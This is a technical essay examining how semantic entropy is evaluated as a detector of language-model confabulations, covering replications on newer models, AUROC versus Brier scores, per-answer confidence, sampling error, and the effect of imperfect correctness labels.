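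Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that accompany some of the datasets because, they report, models given the passages were too accurate for a meaningful study of confabulations. This makes statistical sense, since at 95% accuracy only 20 of 400 answers would be wrong and the standard error for one dataset would rise to about 0.06. But SQuAD questions were written for readers who have the passage, and without it a question may be ambiguous or the model may have to guess. Guessing tends to produce scattered answers, the kind of error that semantic entropy is good at finding. The 0.790 therefore measures how well semantic entropy detects errors when models answer from memory and are often wrong. Asking a model about a supplied document is more like CoQA, where the 2023 figure was 0.77.

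GPT-4's marks do not distinguish between kinds of error either. Semantic entropy is meant to catch confabulations, but the wrong answers in the test include consistent errors, which it cannot catch, so Farquhar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. AUROC is an average over the wrong answers. To take invented numbers, if a fifth of the wrong answers were consistent errors with an average of 0.4, the rest would need an average of 0.89 to give 0.79 overall. However, a confabulation is by definition a wrong answer that changes when the model is sampled again, so a high score on confabulations alone would be close to guaranteed. The figure for all errors is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust an answer.

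### Newer models

All of these models are old by late 2026. Farquhar and colleagues say in their blog post that newer ones already existed when the *Nature* paper came out.

The closest replication is by Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They kept the ten samples at temperature 1, the separate answer at 0.1 and a language model as the marker, and used the discrete version of semantic entropy. Their four models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, date from 2024 and 2025. Semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.826 on TriviaQA, 0.760 on BioASQ and 0.702 on a set of medical exam questions. The average log-probability of the tokens in the marked answer, a token-level score, had mean AUROCs of 0.646, 0.662 and 0.622. The replication was broadly successful, although results differed widely between models. Each test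 set had only about 150 questions, and when Phillips and colleagues resampled the questions at random, the AUROC of semantic entropy typically moved by 0.03 to 0.06.

In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) report much lower AUROC scores. They tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, on eight datasets, including all five from the *Nature* paper. On those five, semantic entropy averages 0.65 for Llama 3 8B and 0.59 for GPT-4o mini. A length-normalised entropy computed from the tokens of a single answer averages 0.66 and 0.69 for the same two models. Villani and colleagues were proposing a rival score, so they had no special reason to optimise semantic entropy's performance. Their set-up also differed in several ways. They marked the answer each model gave when it always chose the most likely token, and they used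 GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, to do the marking. In some of their tests, only about 4% of 500 answers were wrong.

A third study, *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), tested two compressed models small enough to run on a user's device, on 200 TriviaQA questions each. Semantic entropy ranked first of four detectors on one model and last on the other. The models answered only 5 and 12 questions correctly, so very little follows from these rankings. For the second model, the 95% interval for semantic entropy runs from 0.50 to 0.86, which includes both chance and the *Nature* average.

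| Model | Study | AUROC of semantic entropy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | *Does the Ranking Hold?* | 0.892 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Phillips and colleagues | 0.884 |
| Qwen3 4B | Phillips and colleagues | 0.844 |
| Ministral 8B | Phillips and colleagues | 0.823 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Phillips and colleagues | 0.752 |
| Llama 3 8B | Villani and colleagues | 0.703 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | *Does the Ranking Hold?* | 0.691 |
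| GPT-4o mini | Villani and colleagues | 0.555 |

Phillips and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 3B answered 64% of TriviaQA questions correctly, but in *Does the Ranking Hold?* it answered only 6% correctly. The choice of questions cannot explain a difference that large, so the cause is probably the prompt, the marking or the compression. An AUROC depends on these conditions as much as on the uncertainty score being tested.

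One reason for the variation is how often a model repeats its mistakes. Phillips and colleagues found that Qwen3 gave many wrong answers, as well as many right ones, with a semantic entropy of zero. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports, for seven datasets, the share of wrong answers for which all samples fell into one cluster, giving zero entropy. The share ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on summaries of financial documents. These answers limit AUROC, because a wrong answer with zero entropy can at best tie with a right one, which counts as half a point. If a share $f$ of the wrong answers have zero entropy, AUROC cannot exceed $1 - f/2$. The limit is about 0.8 for AmbigQA and 0.505 for the financial summaries, which is barely better than chance.

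Phillips and colleagues warn that larger models may fail differently from the small ones they tested. None of these replications covers the strongest models of 2026.

### The case against the Brier score

The Brier score, proposed by the meteorologist Glenn Brier in 1950, is the best-known alternative to AUROC for judging probabilities. In its simplest form, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Taking the top-cluster probabilities in the six-question example as confidence in the marked answers gives a Brier score of 0.265, while saying 0.5 every time would give 0.25. Squaring the probabilities, which made no difference to AUROC, lowers the Brier score to 0.235.

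Kuhn and colleagues rejected the Brier score. They argue that a language model gives a probability for a string, but the Brier score would require the total probability of every possible way of saying the correct answer. They call this intractable because "we do not have access to probabilities about meanings". In their view, they can still estimate entropy by sampling because it is an expected value.

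Semantic entropy is the expected value of $-\ln P(c \mid x)$, where $c$ is the meaning of a sampled answer. Sampling can approximate the average, but each term still contains the probability of a meaning. This isn't a problem for entropy over strings, because the model gives the probability of each string. But estimating semantic entropy requires estimating the probabilities of meanings, which were supposed to be unavailable. The 2023 formula estimates them by adding up the probabilities of the sampled strings in each cluster. If these sums are too inaccurate for a Brier score, they are also too inaccurate for the entropy.

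The probability of a meaning is also an expected value, and a simpler one. It is the average of a variable that is 1 when a sampled answer has that meaning and 0 otherwise, so the share of samples in that meaning's cluster estimates it directly. If a model has a 70% probability of giving an answer that means Paris, seven out of ten samples will have that meaning on average. The share from a single set of ten is noisy, with a standard error of 0.14, but it is an unbiased estimate.

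Entropy has no unbiased estimator in general, according to a 2003 result by Liam Paninski cited in *SENECA* (2026), a paper on estimating entropy from small samples. This is because the expected value of anything computed from the counts in ten samples is a polynomial in the underlying probabilities, and entropy contains logarithms. Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 0.9 and London 0.1. Over many sets of ten samples, the average share for Paris is exactly 0.9, but the average discrete semantic entropy is 0.27, below the true value of 0.33. Sampling is therefore better suited to estimating the probability of a meaning than to estimating semantic entropy, which is the opposite of the 2023 paper's argument.

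It is even possible to estimate a Brier score without estimating any probabilities first. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) describes a language model that can produce samples but cannot report how probable they are. To evaluate it, the researchers use a version of the Brier score for several possible outcomes, in which higher is better:

$$\text{Brier}(P, y) = 2P(y) - \sum_x P(x)^2$$

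Here $y$ is the correct outcome. The sum is the probability that two independent samples match, so two samples are enough for an unbiased estimate of the score. The estimate adds one point for each correct sample and subtracts one if the two samples match. The researchers applied this to short pieces of text. On ordinary language models, whose probabilities are available, the score had a correlation of −0.97 with the standard measure of prediction error.

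The same method works for meanings. Suppose a model gives Paris 0.7 and Rome 0.3, and Paris is correct. The formula gives $1.4 - 0.58 = 0.82$. Two samples are both Paris 49% of the time, which scores $2 - 1 = 1$. They disagree 42% of the time, which also scores 1, and are both Rome 9% of the time, which scores −1. The average is $0.49 + 0.42 - 0.09 = 0.82$. The method requires judging whether an answer is correct and whether two answers mean the same, and the 2024 procedure already does both. Ten samples give 45 pairs to average over.

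Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, built a calibration test based on cluster shares and ran it on five commercial model families, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, without token probabilities. They found that although the share of a meaning chosen in advance is unbiased, the share of the largest cluster is too high on average, because the same samples are used to choose the cluster and to measure its share. If a model is split evenly between two answers, the larger cluster in ten samples will have an average share of 0.62, although neither answer has a probability above 0.5. Wang and colleagues avoid this bias by choosing the answer with one set of samples and measuring its share in another.

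The 2024 experiments produced almost all the data needed for a Brier score. The graded answer was sampled separately at low temperature, so the ten other samples did not affect which answer was graded. A few more entailment checks would have identified the graded answer's cluster, and that cluster's share of the samples could then have been compared with GPT-4's grade to compute the score.

### What remains of the argument

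Kuhn and colleagues are right that nobody can list every wording of an answer and add up the probabilities. A method that relies on string probabilities will miss any unsampled wordings. Counting samples per cluster avoids this, since each sample adds to its cluster's share however it is worded, but it still misses unsampled meanings. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.02, ten samples will all miss it 82% of the time, and in those cases its estimated probability will be zero.

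How much this matters depends on the measure. Under the simple Brier score, the penalty for a correct answer is 0.96 if the model gave it probability 0.02, and 1 if the model gave it probability 0. Under a logarithmic score, where the penalty is $-\ln p$ for a correct answer given probability $p$, the penalties are 3.9 and infinity. Estimates of semantic entropy can be too low when there are many rare meanings. With 50 equally likely meanings the true value is 3.91, but ten samples can never give more than 2.30.

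In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared discrete semantic entropy from ten samples with a reference value computed from 100 samples and their token probabilities. The ten-sample estimate was too low on average. For Gemma 3, its typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.3 on HotpotQA, whose questions come with background text, and 1.3 on BioASQ, where some questions have as many as 15 acceptable answers.

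Their correction borrows from population ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen from the number they have seen only once. If ten answers form clusters of 7, 1, 1 and 1, three of the ten have a meaning that appears only once, which suggests that roughly 0.3 of the probability lies on meanings outside the sample. Correcting for the missing meanings cut the typical error on BioASQ to 0.8. McCabe and colleagues also found that an estimate of the total number of meanings flagged wrong answers as well as or better than most of the more elaborate scores they tried. This fits the 2023 result for simple counting, and it suggests that questions can still be ranked well when the probabilities are quite inaccurate.

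Researchers can also search for the missing meanings directly. The method in *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024), a retitled version of Aichberger and colleagues' paper, replaces a word in the first answer where the change is likely to alter the answer's meaning, then lets the model continue from there. One answer found this way usually improved error detection more than up to ten ordinary samples did. But the method doesn't sample answers in proportion to their probability, so counting them would not estimate a credence unless the researcher reweighted them.

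The 2024 procedure samples from a truncated distribution, so a cluster's share estimates how often the model gives the cluster's answer under those sampling settings, which may be more or less often than under its full distribution. Clustering mistakes, such as the split over the BSkyB dates, distort both the shares and the semantic entropy, so they are no reason to prefer one to the other.

A better reason for using AUROC than the one Kuhn and colleagues gave is that it can compare scores on different scales. Their experiments compare an entropy, a number of clusters, the average overlap between strings and the probability of the word "True". Only the last is a probability that an answer is correct, so it is the only one with a Brier score as it stands. The *Nature* paper calls AUROC "widely used" and does not repeat the argument about intractability. That is enough justification for choosing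 between error detectors, but it does not explain why there is no Brier score for the cluster probabilities, which the same ten samples would have supplied.

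## Does semantic entropy express confidence in an answer or about a question?

Semantic entropy gives each question a single number, however many different answers the model produces. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France ten times and answers "Paris" nine times and "Rome" once. Its discrete semantic entropy is 0.33. A model that answers "Rome" nine times and "Paris" once has the same entropy, because the formula adds up the same two terms. The first model favours Paris and the second favours Rome, so their shared entropy cannot be a credence that Paris is the capital.

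Cluster probabilities do distinguish the two models, since the Paris cluster has a probability of 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. Each cluster probability belongs to one answer and lies between 0 and 1, so it is the natural candidate for a credence. Semantic entropy summarises all the cluster probabilities without keeping track of which probability belongs to which answer. Ilia and Aziz, in *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024), describe entropy as a way to express a model's uncertainty about a prompt "independently of any one response". Newer variants have the same limitation. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by the distance between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), but still computes one entropy per question.

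Cluster probabilities can stand in for credences only if the possible answers exclude one another. Suppose a model is asked ten times for a city in France and names a different French city each time. Each answer has a cluster probability of 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 2.30, the highest that ten samples allow. Yet all ten answers are right, and a well-informed person would have a credence near 1 in each of them. McCabe and colleagues compiled 131 open questions like this, some with hundreds of correct answers that differ in meaning. The problem mostly disappears for trivia questions with a single right answer.

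### Confidence that the model will be right

A number for a whole question could be a credence in the proposition that the model will answer the question correctly. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish this confidence about a question from confidence in a single response. They compare it with the model's expected accuracy on the question, which is the share of its answers that would be correct over indefinitely many samples.

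Confidence about a question and confidence in an answer need different tests. If a model's expected accuracy on a question and its confidence are both 0.7, the squared error against the expected accuracy is 0. Against single answers, the average squared error is 0.21, because 70% of the answers are right, with a squared error of 0.09 each, and 30% are wrong, with a squared error of 0.49 each. The difference is 0.7 × 0.3, the variance of correctness. Yang and colleagues prove that the two Brier scores always differ by this variance, averaged over the questions.

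Confidence about a question is useful in its own right. Yang and colleagues predicted whether at least one of 64 attempts at a mathematics problem would succeed. For the model Qwen3 8B, predictions based on whether one sampled answer was right had a mean squared error of 0.154. A small classifier they trained to predict expected accuracy from the model's internal state had an error of 0.013.

Semantic entropy is not a credence that the model will be right either. It is not on the same probability scale as a model's stated confidence, so *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two only by correlation. Rescaling entropy is easy, but it doesn't solve a deeper problem. If the cluster probabilities are the model's credences, its credence that it will be right depends on how it chooses an answer, and entropy does not determine that credence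 for either of the obvious ways of choosing.

In the six-question example, one question has answer clusters of 5 and 5, and another has clusters of 6, 3 and 1. The last column of this table gives the chance that a randomly sampled answer is right if the cluster probabilities are accurate credences.

| Cluster sizes | Semantic entropy | Top-cluster probability | Chance that a random sample is right |
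|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.46 |

The model is more certain about the 5-5 question by entropy, but more certain about the 6-3-1 question by top-cluster probability. If each cluster's probability is its chance of being right, a system that always gives the most common answer does better on the 6-3-1 question, with a 0.6 chance of being right against 0.5. A system that gives one random sample does better on the 5-5 question. Its chance of being right is the sum of the squared cluster probabilities, which is 0.5 for the 5-5 question and 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01, or 0.46, for the 6-3-1 question. In this example, the entropy order therefore suits a system that gives one random sample, and the top-cluster order suits one that gives its most common answer.

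Two questions can even have the same entropy when their leading answers have very different probabilities. Ten samples split into clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1 have an entropy of 1.09, as do ten split into clusters of 4, 3 and 3, but the largest cluster has 60% of the samples in the first case and 40% in the second. Entropy does still set a lower bound of $e^{-SE}$ on the largest cluster's probability. This bound is 0.72 when the entropy is 0.33, but only 0.34 when it is 1.09.

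The two scores rank questions with only one or two clusters in the same order, because entropy then falls steadily as the larger cluster grows. On CoQA, Kuhn and colleagues found fewer than two clusters per question on average, even for wrong answers, so the scores would probably rank most of those questions alike. On TriviaQA, the average for wrong answers was nearly four, so the rankings could differ much more.

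Some researchers convert entropy into a confidence score. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), zero entropy becomes a confidence of 1, and confidence falls smoothly towards 0 as entropy rises. Any such conversion ranks questions in the same order as entropy does, so it would still give the 5-5 question more confidence than the 6-3-1 question. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) asks each question in five wordings and defines two confidence scores, the share of the answers that match the chosen one and 1 minus the entropy. If the five answers split three to two, the share is 0.6. The entropy is 0.67 with natural logarithms and 0.97 with logarithms to base 2, so the second score is either 0.33 or 0.03. The choice of logarithm doesn't affect AUROC, but it matters a great deal if the score is read as a degree of belief.

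### The answer that gets the mark

Farquhar and colleagues graded an answer that they sampled separately, at a temperature of 0.1, and this answer can fall outside the largest cluster. Suppose that a model, asked who wrote the play *Edward II*, answers "William Shakespeare" with probability 0.4, "Christopher Marlowe" with 0.35 and "Kit Marlowe" with 0.25, and that the first word determines the rest. The two Marlowe answers are correct and form a cluster with a probability of 0.6. A temperature of 0.1 raises each answer's probability to the tenth power and rescales the results to add up to one. This increases the probability of "William Shakespeare", the most likely single string, to 0.79, so the graded answer is usually wrong even though the largest cluster is right.

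The question's semantic entropy is 0.67 whichever answer the low-temperature draw produces. The AUROC calculation would therefore use the same score for Marlowe, the correct answer, as for Shakespeare, a wrong one. The cluster probability of the marked answer would be 0.6 for Marlowe and 0.4 for Shakespeare. A calibration test that used the largest cluster's share instead would assign 0.6 to either answer.

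### Rival answers to one question

The usual test only compares answers to different questions, so a score could do well by measuring how hard each question is, without using any information about the answers. For example, the share of quiz players who get each question right might well separate a model's correct answers from its errors.

A researcher can see the difference between a question's difficulty and confidence in an answer by marking several answers to each question. Suppose that eight of ten different answers to an easy question are right, but only two of ten answers to a hard question are. If a score depends only on the question and is higher for the easy one, all ten answers to a question get the same score. Of the 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, this score puts 64 in the correct order, ties 32 and reverses 4, so its AUROC is 0.80, whereas a score that ranked every right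 answer above every wrong one would get 1.

Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024) ran a test of this kind in *Semantic Density*. They object that semantic entropy is "prompt-wise", meaning that it gives every response to a prompt the same score, and propose a score for single answers. A small language model compares the answer being scored with every distinct answer that the main model generated for the question, including the scored answer itself. An equivalent answer counts as 1, an unrelated one as 0.5 and a contradictory one as 0. Semantic density is the average of these values, weighted by each generated answer's length-normalised probability.

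If every pair of answers is either equivalent or contradictory, semantic density equals the cluster probability. Three contradictory answers with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have densities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. But two unrelated answers with equal weights have densities of 0.75 each, which could not be coherent credences in mutually exclusive answers.

Qiu and Miikkulainen tested seven models, from Llama 2 13B to Mixtral 8x22B, on four question sets. They generated ten answers per question and marked each unique answer by its word overlap with the reference. Semantic density had the highest AUROC in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and question set, with values from 0.68 to 0.87, while semantic entropy ranged from 0.55 to 0.69. Even an answer's length-normalised probability, which ignores meaning but is specific to that answer, had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 27 of the 28.

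These figures support the view that semantic entropy loses something by giving rival answers the same score, but they do not measure how much. Qiu and Miikkulainen generated their answers with diverse beam search, which looks for likely strings that differ from each other, instead of the usual method of drawing answers at random in proportion to their probability. This may also have made semantic entropy perform worse.

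Marking every answer is also a weaker test of semantic entropy's rivals than it might seem. With 400 questions, half easy and half hard as in the example above, only 6,400 of the 4 million pairs of a right and a wrong answer would come from the same question. A more direct test would calculate a separate AUROC for each question that has both right and wrong answers. Semantic entropy would score exactly 0.5 on every one, because it gives all answers to the same question the same value.

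### The biography test

One experiment in the *Nature* paper did score claims. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little coverage elsewhere. They used a language model to split the biographies into 150 factual claims, checked each claim by hand and found 45 false.

For each claim, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model write six questions that the claim might have answered, and GPT-4 then answered each question three times. Generating the original sentence again would not have shown whether GPT-4 was sure of the claim, since a new sentence might describe a person's family where the old one described a job. They computed discrete semantic entropy over the three new answers plus the original claim, and averaged it over the six questions to get the claim's score. If more than half of the answers to a question included a phrase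 such as "not available" or "unknown", they set its entropy to the maximum. They also relaxed the clustering rule so that two answers matched if either one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other, which would put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in the same cluster.

Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both comparison methods, which were asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true and a version of P(True) that used the share of "yes" answers in ten attempts. P(True) was slightly better at one setting, where the system declined to endorse the least certain 20% of claims. The test was small, with 45 false claims. At an AUROC of around 0.8, the standard error would be about 0.04, or more if false claims tend to come from the same biographies.

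The score in this test belongs to a proposition, but the entropy calculation still counts the claim as one answer among four. Suppose the claim gives a birth year of 1952 and all three new answers say 1954. The clusters have sizes 3 and 1, and the entropy is 0.56. If two of the new answers say 1952 and one says 1954, the sizes and the entropy are the same, even though the new answers now mostly support the claim instead of contradicting it. The share of new answers that match the claim would distinguish the two cases, since it is 0 in the first and 0.67 in the second.

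The test also never ranks rival claims against each other, such as 1952 and 1954 as birth years for the same person. It ranks claims about different facts, such as one person's birth year and another person's job. The scores depend partly on how well the questions fit the claim. Farquhar and colleagues report that the questions were not always well targeted and that writing them was the main source of errors.

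### Sampling error

A cluster probability calculated from ten samples is an estimate. If an answer has a true probability of 0.7, its share of ten samples will be 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, and 0.9 or more another 15% of the time. Reducing the standard deviation of that share from 0.14 to 0.05 would take 84 samples.

Errors of this size distort a ranking less than they distort a credence. Suppose the answer to another question has a true probability of 0.5. Ten samples for each question will rank that answer and the first one correctly 76% of the time, tie them 12% of the time and reverse them 12% of the time. A researcher can therefore get a respectable AUROC from shares that are often off by 0.1 or 0.2.

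Discrete semantic entropy is even coarser with fewer than ten samples. Five samples allow seven possible values, and two samples allow only two values, because the answers either agree or do not.

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, estimate semantic entropy in a Bayesian way, which means that they start with a belief about the cluster probabilities and update it as samples arrive. For a question with $K$ possible meanings, their belief about the cluster probabilities is

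$$\text{Dirichlet}(\alpha + c_1, \ldots, \alpha + c_K)$$

where $c_j$ is the number of samples with meaning $j$. The Dirichlet distribution is a standard way to represent uncertainty about a set of probabilities that add up to one, and $\alpha$ works like a number of imaginary samples added to each cluster at the start. With two possible meanings and $\alpha = 1$, ten matching answers give the larger cluster an expected probability of 11/12, or 0.92, and the question an expected entropy of 0.25. The discrete estimate would be a probability of 1 and an entropy of 0.

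The full method also uses token probabilities. If the model gives the string "It's Paris" a probability of 0.6, the probability of the Paris cluster must be at least 0.6, because other wordings can only add to it. The number of possible meanings is unknown, so Ciosek and colleagues use 200 separate questions to estimate how often each number occurs. The method can also keep sampling until its estimate of the entropy is precise enough, so harder questions get more samples.

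Ciosek and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 24B on four of the five datasets from the *Nature* paper. With adaptive sampling, their estimator matched the AUROC of the earlier estimators with 59% as many samples on average. The table gives the mean AUROC over the twelve combinations of model and dataset when every question gets the same number of samples.

| Samples per question | Discrete semantic entropy | Bayesian estimate |
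|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The Bayesian estimate does better than chance with a single sample because a string with a high probability rules out a high entropy. Its advantage over discrete semantic entropy shrinks as the number of samples grows. With two samples, discrete semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.68, although it depends only on whether the two answers agree.

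The belief in this method is the researcher's belief about how often the model gives each answer, not the model's belief about the world. Someone could be certain that a model answers "Rome" 90% of the time without having any credence that Rome is correct. The method also produces an expected probability for each cluster, which could serve as an estimate for a single answer, but Ciosek and colleagues evaluate only the entropy, with AUROC.

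Ciosek and colleagues found two bugs while adapting the code that Farquhar and colleagues had released. One occasionally put identical strings into different clusters, because the small entailment model made mistakes. If ten copies of "Paris" were split nine to one, the entropy would be 0.33 instead of 0, and the larger cluster's share would be 0.9 instead of 1.

The other bug sometimes made the probabilities of the sampled strings add up to more than one, because the code did not store the probability of the special token that ends an answer. Suppose a model starts with "Paris" with probability 0.8, then stops half the time and continues with ", France" the other half. "Paris" and "Paris, France" each have a probability of 0.4. Without the ending token, the code records 0.8 for "Paris" and 0.4 for "Paris, France", a total of 1.2. This bug does not affect discrete semantic entropy, which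 ignores token probabilities. The Bayesian estimator could not work with such numbers, because it treats string probabilities as minimum values for the clusters, and cluster probabilities cannot add up to one if their minimums add up to 1.2.

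## How much do the correctness labels shape the scores?

AUROC compares the scores of right and wrong answers, so the answers must first be labelled right or wrong. Researchers mostly use software to label them, and it makes mistakes. If the mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty scores, they pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5 but tend to keep the methods in the same order. If the mistakes are related to the scores, they can put a worse method ahead of a better one.

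### Ways of marking an answer

Nearly all labelling methods compare the model's answer with a reference answer that comes with the question. The oldest ones count shared words. The ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3 that Kuhn and colleagues used, for example, penalises long answers. Suppose the reference is a single word and a correct answer contains that word among $n$ words. The usual version of ROUGE-L is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the answer's words that match, which is $1/n$, and the share of the reference's words that match, which is 1. This gives

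$$F = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{1}{n} \cdot 1}{\frac{1}{n} + 1} = \frac{2}{n+1}$$

The threshold of 0.3 therefore rejects every correct answer of six words or more. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists several studies that used a threshold of 0.5, which rejects correct answers longer than about three words. Answers in the *Nature* study averaged 96 characters, or roughly 16 words, and would score about 0.12. Word overlap can also accept a wrong answer, since "The capital of France is Rome" scores 0.83 against "The capital of France is Paris".

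BLEU, another overlap measure, looks for matching runs of up to four words. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a widely used implementation returns zero whenever either text has fewer than four words, so the answer "Paris" scores zero even when the reference answer is "Paris". Most of the reference answers in the question sets the paper examines have only one or two words.

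Embedding methods measure how close the embeddings of the two texts are, but they still need a threshold to turn closeness into a label. A judging model needs no threshold if the prompt asks for yes or no, as in the *Nature* study.

Santilli and colleagues compared these methods with human judgments. Qwen2.5 7B answered 450 questions, 150 each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA (a set of short factual questions), and four people marked every answer. The human marks agreed best with those of two judging models, Qwen2.5 72B with the *Nature* prompt and AlignScore, a much smaller model trained to compare texts. Next came a version of ROUGE-L that accepts an answer only if it contains all the words of the reference in order. Its labels don't depend on the answer's length, but a model could pass by listing several guesses, such as "Paris, Rome or London". The usual version of ROUGE-L and the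 embedding methods were sensitive to the threshold. The best threshold differed between question sets, and a poor choice gave nearly every answer the same label.

A marker's labels also depend on the quality of the questions and reference answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues found obvious faults in most of the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judging models disagreed most. One question asks which Canadian-born actor played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*, and the accepted answers include "County of Sutherland". Another asks what kodkods, margays and caracals are, and the only accepted answer is "(Wild) at", presumably a damaged "wild cat". A third asks who became Prime Minister of Canada "in November last year" without giving the year.

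### Random mistakes

Suppose a marker gets each label wrong with probability $p$, whatever the answer's uncertainty score, and that right and wrong answers are equally common. Take one answer labelled right and one labelled wrong. Both labels are true with probability $(1-p)^2$, and in that case the answer labelled right has the lower uncertainty with probability $A$, the true AUROC. Both labels are false with probability $p^2$. The pair is then the wrong way round, and the probability is $1-A$. In the remaining cases, with probability $2p(1-p)$, one label is false, so the two answers are either both right or both wrong. Neither is more likely to have the lower score, so the probability is one half. The measured AUROC is the total:

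$$A(1-p)^2 + (1-A)p^2 + p(1-p) = A(1-2p) + p$$

Ielanskyi and colleagues derive the same formula. With $p = 0.1$, it lowers the *Nature* averages from 0.790 to 0.732 for semantic entropy and from 0.691 to 0.653 for naive entropy. The gap shrinks from 0.099 to 0.079, and the order stays the same. But the published figures already come from imperfect labels, so the formula is more useful for estimating what the scores would be with correct labels. If GPT-4 mislabelled a random 10% of the answers, those scores would be about 0.86 for semantic entropy and 0.74 for naive entropy.

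Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, find the same average effect and add a worst case, in which labeling errors move AUROC by up to twice the error rate. With 10% of labels wrong at random, a detector with a true AUROC of 1 scores 0.90. If the errors instead fall on the most confident tenth of the right answers and the least confident tenth of the wrong ones, it scores 0.81.

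The simple formula does need equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 360 of 400 questions right and the marker mislabels one answer in ten. It labels 36 right answers as wrong and 4 wrong answers as right. The group labelled wrong then contains 36 answers that really are wrong and 36 that are right, so half of it is there by mistake. A result proved by Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, covers groups of any size:

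$$\text{measured AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (r - m)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the share of answers labelled right that are truly right, and $m$ is the share of answers labelled wrong that are truly right. The next table applies this to the *Nature* averages, treating them as true values and assuming 10% random errors.

| Model's accuracy | $r - m$ | Semantic entropy | Naive entropy | Gap |
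|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.732 | 0.653 | 0.079 |
| 70% | 0.75 | 0.717 | 0.643 | 0.074 |
| 90% | 0.49 | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.048 |
| 95% | 0.32 | 0.592 | 0.560 | 0.031 |

Label errors therefore lower AUROC most when a model is nearly always right. This further supports Farquhar and colleagues' decision to withhold the passages that made their questions easy. It is also a reason for care in comparing an older model's AUROC with a stronger one's, because errors by the same marker can lower the stronger model's figure by much more.

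Santilli and colleagues derive an equivalent formula. They call the measured AUROC "unbiased" when label errors are random, but their derivation shows that it shrinks towards 0.5. The order of the methods stays the same, provided that an answer labelled right is more likely to be right than an answer labelled wrong.

### Mistakes that follow the score

The order can change if the marker and the uncertainty score both depend on the same feature of an answer. Length is the clearest example. Suppose there are 400 answers, 100 of each kind below, and a word-overlap rule marks every long answer as incorrect.

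| Kind of answer | Truth | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Short | right | right |
| Long | right | wrong |
| Short | wrong | wrong |
| Long | wrong | wrong |

Suppose a researcher uses length as the uncertainty score, so that longer means less certain. Its true AUROC is 0.5, because half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones are long. But the labels mark the 100 long right answers as wrong, so every answer labelled right is short, while 200 of the 300 labelled wrong are long. If each answer labelled right is paired with each one labelled wrong, the one labelled wrong is longer in two thirds of the pairs and the two tie in the rest, so the measured AUROC is 0.83. Now suppose the researcher uses a score that is unrelated to length and has a true AUROC of 0.80. Of the 300 answers labelled wrong, 200 are wrong and 100 are right, so the measured AUROC is $\frac{2}{3} \times 0.8 + \frac{1}{3}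 \times 0.5 = 0.70$. Even a perfect score would have a measured AUROC of only 0.83, the same as length.

Santilli and colleagues found a milder version of this in real data. They tested eight uncertainty methods with seven labelling functions, on four question sets and four models of about 7 billion parameters. They kept the *Nature* prompt and changed only the labelling. Both the AUROC values and the ranking of the methods depended on the labelling function. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer was competitive when labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but it came last when they came from judging models. The rankings of whole-string probability, which falls as an answer gets longer, and of classifiers trained on the model's internal state also changed a lot.

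Kuhn and colleagues nearly made this point in 2023. They said that longer answers may well be more uncertain when the goal is to match a short reference exactly, as on TriviaQA, and that length normalisation then has less of an advantage. But the link between length and error comes partly from their own marking rule.

When semantic entropy uses the probabilities of whole strings, as in the *Nature* formula without length normalisation, the length of the answers affects the cluster probabilities. Suppose two sampled answers with different meanings have 20 tokens each, with average token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7. The first string is about 14 times as probable as the second, and the semantic entropy is 0.24. With length normalisation, the cluster probabilities are 0.53 and 0.47, and the entropy is 0.69. The discrete version would also give 0.69.

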